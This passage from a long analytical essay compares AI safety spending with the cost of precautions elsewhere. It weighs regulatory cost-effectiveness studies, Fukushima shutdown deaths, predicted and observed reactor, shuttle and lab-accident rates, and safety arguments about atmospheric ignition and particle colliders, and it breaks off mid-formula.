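| 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years eliminates 50% | 0.9% of GDP |
| 0.01% of GDP a year for ten years eliminates 50% | 0.12% of GDP |

The best budget is small if safety work is either nearly useless or very cheap. Jones's simulations don't include safety work as cheap as that in the last two rows, which is partly why they produce such large budgets. But even the last row implies spending about $35 billion a year in a US economy of about $29 trillion.

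### What companies, foundations and governments spend

Jones claims in his slides that even selfish people are "underinvesting in A.I. safety", but one of his closing questions is how much people currently spend on it, which nobody fully knows.

In one of the few figures released from inside a company, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Six percent of the annual figure is $2.4 billion. Anthropic probably spends well below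 this on computing for safety, because the $40 billion also pays for serving customers, but researchers' salaries would add to the cost of safety work.

Foundations have become large funders too. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists about $550 million of donations in 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving would provide more than half of the 2026 money. These totals are rough. Some grants appear twice because one funder passes money to another, and the forecast for the second-largest donor doubles its growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million falls under a programme that also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

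Figures for government spending are the least reliable. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, which is unofficial, estimates that governments spent $100 million to $200 million in 2025, out of a world total of $700 million to $1.25 billion. That total could easily be wrong by a large factor, because it includes at most $250 million of philanthropic spending, less than half of what the funder bulletin lists for the same year.

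Much of the disagreement is about what counts as safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. Protecting a model's weights from theft is ordinary business security as well as a precaution against catastrophe. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A narrow count of safety research would leave that out, whereas Jones's model should include anything people give up to lower the risk. His definition even covers the income a company loses by pausing a model's training, as OpenAI also did that month.

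Even a deliberately generous estimate of safety spending is small next to Jones's budgets. Suppose five companies each spend $2.4 billion a year on safety, foundations give $1.8 billion and governments give $200 million. The total is $14 billion, or about 0.05% of US GDP. Jones's 1% would be about $290 billion, twenty times as much, and his baseline would be about $4.6 trillion. Including monitoring, security and pauses would raise the total, but they would have to add hundreds of billions of dollars to reach even the 1% figure.

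Spending of $14 billion a year also makes Jones's baseline look odd. Under its assumptions, ten years at that level would eliminate only about 0.3% of the removable risk. Anyone who thinks current safety work achieves more than that should prefer one of the rows in the effectiveness table where the best budget is far below 15.8% but still above current spending.

A sudden twentyfold increase might achieve little, however, because there are few people to hire. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guesses that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. New researchers take years to train, so funding would probably work best if it grew with the number of people able to use it. If companies spend too little, much of the reason is that other people would bear most of the harm.

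### The price of 587 life-saving measures

Societies also pay for precautions that save very few lives for the money. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) converted published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to aircraft safety and asbestos controls, into the net cost of saving one year of life. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

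Dividing $10 million by 40 remaining years of life gives $250,000 per year of life. The typical toxin control cost more than ten times that, and adjusting for inflation would roughly double its cost.

In a follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, examined 185 of the measures. They calculated that moving money from the expensive ones to the cheap ones would save 60,200 more lives a year at no extra cost. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder", and opponents of regulation cited the number.

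The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the underlying studies and found that many of the expensive precautions had never taken effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up. No agency had proposed the most expensive measure in the original list, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Yet Tengs and Graham assumed that at least 59 of the unimplemented measures were at least partly in use. If they were wrong, some of the money they wanted to move to better uses was not being spent in the first place.

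Heinzerling also found the same measure listed several times with very different costs. Controlling arsenic at glass plants cost $2.3 million per year of life saved in one entry and $51 million in another. The calculations also left out the benefits of preventing non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which are major purposes of environmental rules.

Her other main objection was to discounting. Tengs and Graham reduced future benefits by 5% for each year of delay, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes toxin controls look much worse, because they mostly prevent cancers that would appear decades later. Radiation controls at phosphorus plants, an example from a popular summary by the think tank NCPA, cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, which is at least $28 million per life. The summary gives the cost as $5.4 million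 per year of life, so if the controls do save one life a decade, that life counts for only about five years.

In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) maintained that moving money to more cost-effective measures would save more lives. Her answers to specific criticisms, which appear in Heinzerling (2002), *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, were that experts believed some firms had adopted toxin controls voluntarily, that medical and safety measures also had uncounted benefits, and that an expert panel on health economics supported discounting. The last two points are reasonable, but it is hard to believe that firms voluntarily adopted controls costing millions of dollars per year of life saved. Heinzerling also complained that Tengs and Graham never disclosed which measures they had assumed were in use.

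The 60,200 figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of lives lost to excessive regulation. Even at face value, more than half of the gain came from medicine, and less than 2% could have come from reallocating the EPA's spending. If anything, the rejected measures are evidence that regulators often turned down precautions whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits. But Heinzerling's criticisms do not change the fact that some life-saving measures cost hundreds of times more than others, and that a society loses lives when it neglects the cheap ones.

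### Deaths after Japan shut its reactors

A precaution can also kill people directly, by taking away something that protected them. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity because of the price rise, and that more people died during very cold weather. It estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself.

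He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, also found extra deaths after the shutdown. They compared the government's electricity-saving targets, which varied between regions and over time, and found that the campaigns to meet them significantly increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. They attributed most of the drop in electricity use to motives other than money. These findings complicate an explanation based on prices alone, but strengthen the case that the power shortage was deadly.

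Even so, whether the shutdown was a mistake depends on how the deaths it caused compare with the deaths it could have been expected to prevent. The accident's own death toll is the wrong comparison, because closing other reactors could only prevent future accidents. If the remaining reactors had a 1 in 100 chance each year of another accident as deadly as Fukushima, a year's shutdown would prevent only a hundredth of that toll on average, and the precaution would look even worse. It would look better if the next accident could have been far deadlier, or if inspectors needed the time to find serious faults.

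The estimate of deaths from high prices also leaves out harm from the extra air pollution, which would count against the shutdown. But the government could have prevented some of the deaths without restarting any reactors, by subsidising winter heating for poor households and telling old people to keep their air conditioning on. Part of the death toll may therefore be due to how Japan handled the shortage rather than to the decision to close the plants.

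### Too much and too little at once

Slowing AI down could do similar harm if AI would otherwise have saved lives. In earlier work that his slides summarise, Jones asked what chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly risk-averse people should accept 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, he found that even quite cautious people should accept about 25%. His spending model leaves out this trade-off because it assumes that AI development goes ahead and that safety spending doesn't delay it.

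Evaluating a precaution that causes delay requires comparing the deaths it prevents with the deaths the delay causes. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Among 340 million Americans, it prevents 340 deaths on average, which at $10 million each would justify spending $3.4 billion. If the same rule delays a new medicine and 500 Americans die waiting for it, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents, at least among people alive now. If it lowers the chance of extinction by ten in a million, it prevents 3,400 deaths on average, far more than the delay causes.

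A country can spend too little on reducing one risk and too much on another, or choose the wrong precautions against a single risk. The evidence of such mistakes is fairly good where analysts can observe both costs and deaths, as with vaccines or electricity. For AI, they can observe only part of the cost and must guess the benefit. Jones makes a strong case for a much larger safety budget if the risk is near 1% and at least some safety work is effective, but his model doesn't show which precautions to fund.

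## Predicted and observed accident rates

The value of a precaution depends on how likely the accident is. For rare accidents, engineers usually have to calculate that probability, because too few have happened to estimate it from the record. Reactors, spacecraft and pathogen laboratories have now operated long enough for some of the predictions to be compared with what happened.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

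Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how they apply it to a reactor. They start with an initiating event, such as a leak, a fire or an earthquake, and draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. To estimate the probability of a system failing, they often use a fault tree, which traces the failure back to individual parts and human errors.

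Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average, and needs electricity to cool its core. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 50. If both fail, the staff have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. (These figures are invented.)

| What happens after outside power fails | Calculation | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
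| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | About 1 in 20 |
| Both generators fail, but staff restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | About 1 in 56,000 |
| Both generators fail and the core overheats | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 1 in 500,000 |

Analysts calculate a reactor's core-damage frequency by adding up the frequencies of all the paths that end in a damaged core. A real assessment has a great many paths. The assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events and runs to over 10,000 pages, according to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018).

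The calculation above assumes that the two generators fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a flood that knocks out the outside supply and both generators, and that the staff then have a 50% chance of restoring power in time. The flood adds 1 in 20,000 per year to the core-damage frequency. An analyst who left it out would underestimate that frequency by a factor of 26.

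Some early estimates relied heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that three subsystems would all have to fail and that each would fail once in a hundred years. The Fukushima plant had 13 backup generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 85 billion.

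Modern assessments allow for shared causes of failure, and Leibstadt's includes 350 groups of parts that could fail together. But analysts can only include causes they have thought of.

### Reactor accidents

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years. After a critical review, the NRC said it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable. More recent assessments of 61 American reactors give core-damage frequencies from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median again about 1 in 20,000. Siu and colleagues say a similar match between the old and new figures for the whole US fleet is largely a coincidence, since the 1975 study did not quantify the risk from earthquakes and fires. For new designs, estimates range from 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000 a year.

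Five commercial power reactors have had major core-damage accidents: one at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, put the world's operating experience at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026. That is one accident per 4,110 reactor-years, a rate about 2.4 times the American limit of one per 10,000 reactor-years.

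The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident. Raju includes three smaller accidents, at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves these out because they affected less than 1% of the core. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, for example, 50 kg of the reactor's more than 100 tons of fuel melted. Fukushima could also be counted as either one accident or three.

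The last column of the table shows how likely at least that many accidents would have been if the rate had really been 1 in 20,000.

| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of so many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,850 | 8.5% |
| Major accidents, Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 4,110 | 0.4% |
| Smaller accidents too, Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 3,425 | 0.07% |
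| Smaller accidents too, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1 in 2,569 | 0.001% |

The probabilities in the last column assume that accidents are independent, but one tsunami wrecked all three Fukushima reactors, so the rows that count Fukushima once are the better test. Raju counts it as three accidents because each reactor contributed its own years of operation, which is reasonable for estimating how often reactors are damaged. The smaller accidents don't match the prediction well either, since it was about a melted core. The first row is therefore the fairest test, and its probability of 8.5% is suggestive but not conclusive.

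Small changes in the accident count can change the result. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count Fukushima once but add a 1967 accident at a British power reactor. With four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, they estimate a rate of 1 in 3,700 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442, which excludes 1 in 20,000.

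The 1975 prediction was also about American reactors, which have had one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the prediction was right, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time. From the American record alone, Siu and colleagues calculate that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 reactor-years. One accident is too little evidence to judge the prediction.

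### Raju's test of the manufacturers' figures

Raju drew a much stronger conclusion from the worldwide record. He tested figures for three new reactor designs being offered to India, including the French company Areva's claim that its EPR would suffer core damage once in 1.4 million reactor-years.

Raju began by treating every possible accident rate as equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities in light of the eight accidents on his list. If the true rate is λ and reactors have run for T years in total, the probability of n accidents is

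(λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

Rates become more credible if they make eight accidents likely, and less credible if they don't. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a total (T) of 15,247 reactor-years. At Areva's rate, about 0.01 accidents would be expected in that time. Raju calculated that the probability of the true rate being that low was about 5 in a trillion trillion. Counting Fukushima as one accident raised this to about 3 in a billion billion.

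One objection is that none of the eight accidents happened in an EPR. Most of the world's reactor-years come from much older designs, which nobody claims are as safe as the EPR is supposed to be. Raju anticipated this objection and built a second model, in which the accident rate falls steadily as the industry gains experience. In this model, the probability that Areva's figure was right rose to about 1 in 100 billion, again with Fukushima counted once.

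But Raju assumed that safety had improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the average rate on his count, 1 in 1,906. His model therefore gave Areva's claim almost no chance of being true, even before he added any accident data. It also assigned the same rate to every reactor operating at a given time, so a new design could not be safer than the rest.

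Raju's test shows that the world's reactors have, on the whole, been far less safe than manufacturers say their new ones will be. It doesn't show that the claims about the new reactors are false, but the record doesn't support those claims either. Demonstrating a rate below 1 accident in 1.4 million reactor-years with 95% confidence would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident. The 415 reactors now in operation would need about 10,000 years to accumulate that many.

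### Near misses

Researchers can get more evidence from the same years of operation by studying near misses, which nuclear engineers call precursors. For example, the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi reactors also flooded a neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived and the staff prevented core damage.

For each precursor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They add up these probabilities and divide the total by the years of reactor operation. For example, fifty near misses that each had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging a core count as a tenth of an accident. If they happened over 1,000 reactor-years, the estimated rate is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

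When Wheatley and colleagues applied this method to American reactors, they found that the core-damage frequency fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute the fall to equipment operators added and lessons they learned under the NRC's action plan. The recent rate was close to what PRA predicts. They also made rougher estimates for other regions, where they had to infer the probabilities from official severity scores.

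| Region | Reactor-years | Estimated rate without the major accidents | Estimated rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 1 in 17,000 | No major accident |
| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1 in 9,100 | No major accident |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 740 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

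The row for Japan, South Korea and India shows the main weakness of the method. Without the events of March 2011, the region looks nearly as safe as western Europe. Near misses are mostly equipment faults and human errors, so they are little help in estimating the risk of a rare natural disaster that overwhelms all of a plant's defences at once. They are also not a fully independent check on PRA, because analysts use PRA models to judge how close each near miss came to an accident. About 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were types of event that the NRC's models had left out.

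Even so, the hundredfold improvement supports the NRC's main reply to its critics. Siu and colleagues argue that worldwide statistics treat all reactors as interchangeable, even though plants differ in design, location and operation, and have changed a great deal since the accidents. By current assessments, the riskiest American boiling-water reactor has about 20 times the core-damage frequency of the safest. An average over every reactor since the 1950s is therefore a poor guide to any one plant today. Siu and colleagues concede, however, that analysts should re-examine their models when the statistics and the predictions differ widely.

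The reply is convincing within its scope, but later improvements don't make the earlier predictions more accurate. The NRC used near misses to estimate a core-damage frequency of about 1 in 435 for American reactors between 1969 and 1979. That is 46 times the rate the Reactor Safety Study predicted in the middle of that period. The NRC's estimate may be somewhat high, because its analysts treated core damage at Three Mile Island as certain, although a stuck valve might have closed in time. It is still the best evidence that early PRA was too optimistic.

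The gap between predicted and observed accident rates probably arose more from omitting whole kinds of accident than from errors in the failure rates of individual parts. Siu and colleagues report that operating experience has broadly confirmed those failure rates, and that early analysts overestimated how often initiating events would occur. But analysts did not model fires in detail until after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. They began to take accidents during shutdown seriously after a French study in 1990 found that these could contribute as much risk as accidents at full power.

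Wortman, Kee and Kannan argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) that PRA also has a built-in bias towards optimism, because it assumes that a disturbance is no more likely to start when the safety systems are down than at any other time. This assumption could be wrong during maintenance if workers who take a backup system out of service are also more likely to cause a disturbance. PRA could instead overstate the risk at a plant whose staff are especially careful during maintenance. Wortman and colleagues don't measure the size of the bias in practice.

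### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

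The shuttle made 135 flights, two of which ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two disasters in that many flights was 39% under the engineers' estimate of the risk and about 1 in 1.1 million under the managers' estimate.

Feynman collected the engineers' opinions after the Challenger accident, so hindsight may have influenced them. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights after Challenger. The engineers' figure implied 1.1 losses in those flights, and one shuttle was lost, Columbia in 2003. NASA had redesigned the boosters before these flights, so the risk may have been lower than the engineers estimated. The managers' figure still looks far too low, because it implied only about a 1 in 900 chance of any loss in the 110 flights.

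NASA could have known this before any accident. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Since each shuttle had two such rockets, even a rate of 1 in 100 per rocket would mean a failure about every 50 flights. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but the need to keep a crew safe was not evidence that the shuttle was safe.

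The main engines had a record too. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, although only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 500 missions' worth for one engine. The experts' estimates of the total risk from the engines varied widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
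|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate closer to management's than to the other engineers', so technical expertise did not guarantee a realistic number. The shuttle is also weak evidence against probabilistic risk assessment, because NASA's officials had explicitly preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities for crewed flights. Their figure expressed their confidence, and a calculation based on the rocket record would have shown that it was unrealistic.

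### Pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes have frequent small accidents and occasional large ones. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) collects published reports of 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. One type of salmonella caused half of the infections. The paper also lists 16 escapes of pathogens, mostly from research laboratories.

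Three of the escapes, in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, involved the virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease. The Beijing escape led to 11 cases. The largest escape was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, when a factory making a vaccine against the bacterium Brucella used expired disinfectant and 10,528 people caught brucellosis. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. The two reviews drew on different sets of reports, so the higher number doesn't mean that laboratories became more dangerous.

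These counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how much work laboratories did worldwide. The United States has better figures for its most strictly regulated pathogens. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, of which 11 involved infections. None of the people infected died or infected anyone else. If the number of people with permission to work with these pathogens was similar each year to the 10,639 in 2010, the rate was about one infection per 6,800 worker-years.

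All such figures probably leave out many accidents. According to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes an anonymous survey in Belgium that uncovered many unknown incidents and led to an estimate of about 1,000 possible incidents a year in that country. Many of these may have been trivial, since Blacksell and colleagues suspect that published reports favour serious accidents. Under-reporting makes laboratories look safer than they are, but it can also make the average accident look more serious than it is.

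The greatest concern is research that creates "potential pandemic pathogens". *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines these as pathogens that may be very contagious and very deadly and are not currently present in humans. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used infection records from high-containment laboratories to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

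The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done this kind of research on H5N1 bird flu, used the same data to estimate one pandemic every 33 billion years. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, he argued that his laboratory's special precautions made it much safer than the laboratories in the records. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

Fouchier objects, as the NRC did, that an average over many sites may not describe a particular one. Extra precautions probably do help, but a figure like 33 billion years leaves almost no room for a mistake in the calculation or an accident that gets past several precautions at once, as the Fukushima tsunami did. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure could easily be too high for a very careful laboratory, but it is hard to believe it is millions of times too high.

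The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. This range is wide but much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's.

The accident record can't settle the dispute. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would imply a 1% to 10% chance of a pandemic, so both sides would expect none in that time. People also disagree about whether research caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

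### Accidents that can happen only once

Wortman and colleagues point out that a real reactor suffers core damage at most once, so its "frequency" is an odd concept. It is useful because there are hundreds of reactors, and the rest keep running after one is destroyed. No such group exists for an accident that would kill everyone. Near misses could still provide some evidence, and AI companies could record them as nuclear regulators do. But to convert a near miss into a probability, an analyst has to know what else would have had to go wrong, and nobody has a tested model of that for AI. AI models also change within months, whereas Wheatley and colleagues could pool decades of experience with similar reactors.

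Humanity's survival so far does not show that the risk of extinction is low. Anyone alive to check the record would find that extinction had never happened, whether the yearly risk was one in a billion or one in a hundred.

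## Safety arguments for accidents that have never happened

Physicists have had to judge by argument alone whether an experiment could destroy the world, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse too. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton.

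Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, checked the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). The best-known version of the calculation dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test. In it, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose energy by radiation. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

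*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists therefore made the pessimistic assumptions that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most powerful of the likely reactions.

Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post that works through the calculation, puts the ratio of loss to gain in the thousands at lower temperatures. The ratio fell to 1.6 at about 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The air would also have to reach the higher temperature throughout a ball 57 metres in radius, because energy would leak out of a smaller one. By the post's estimate, the first bomb released about a hundred-millionth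 of the energy needed.

Teller and his co-authors still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Other physicists did that work over the following decades. A separate group repeated the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 calculation assumed.

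Bethe also made a simpler argument in a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted as Bethe (2020). The air around an atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be less frequent in that air than in stars, which burn slowly.

The evidence that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere is now overwhelming, but the physicists had less of it when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain by then. In the same article, the historian Alex Wellerstein says he suspects that Bethe later played down how much concern remained. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) praises the scientists for taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists had a strong motive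 to find that the bomb was safe to test.

### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts of this episode include a numerical limit. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

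If the story is true, Compton set three in a million as the tolerable risk of ending the world. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk that high would have meant 6,900 expected deaths. Each person's risk would have been 1 in 333,000, well below the yearly risk that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as unacceptable.

There are good reasons to doubt the story, however. When another scientist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's words in it match his 1956 memoir almost exactly. It is also unclear how anyone could have calculated a chance "slightly less" than three in a million, because the 1946 calculation produced a ratio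 of energy loss to energy gain, not a probability.

Compton may have mentioned such a limit in conversation, and Bethe believed that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. But the figure is poor evidence of how the project made decisions. *If Anyone Builds It* nevertheless presents it as fact. Horgan misquotes it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter, and *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) points out the same mistake in a newspaper.

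### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva opened, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, or "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a collision could tip empty space into a lower energy state, and that the change would spread outwards at the speed of light.

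The main reply to fears about colliders is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can produce.

This argument has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits the nearly stationary Moon, whatever the collision creates flies off at high speed and may pass through without doing harm. When two beams meet head-on in a collider, the products can move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists dealt with this for strange matter in 1999. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any dangerous fragments, which would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. From the observed number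 of exploding stars, the physicists calculated that RHIC's risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often others are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's age to put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late.

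The argument about black holes changed more often. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives the history:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Physicists say no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole |
| 2001 | Two teams show that the LHC could, under certain assumptions |
| 2003 | A CERN group says such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation |
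| 2004 | A pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questions it |
| 2008 | A new study argues that the LHC is safe even if black holes don't evaporate |

In the 2008 study, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments, each covering the possibility that the one before it was wrong. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would have made black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability.

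Johnson is right that this history looks like a search for reasons to support a fixed conclusion. All five members of the LHC's safety group worked in the theory division of CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. John Ellis, one of CERN's leading theorists, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter. He may well be correct, but outsiders had little chance to check, because nearly everyone with the necessary expertise had some connection to the experiment. The reviewers also relied on physics that the collider was supposed to test, including Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed.

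### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that a safety report can't give the probability of a catastrophe. It can only give the probability if its own reasoning is sound. They write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where

- P(X) is the probability of the catastrophe;
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) the probability that it is flawed;
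- P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report;
- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

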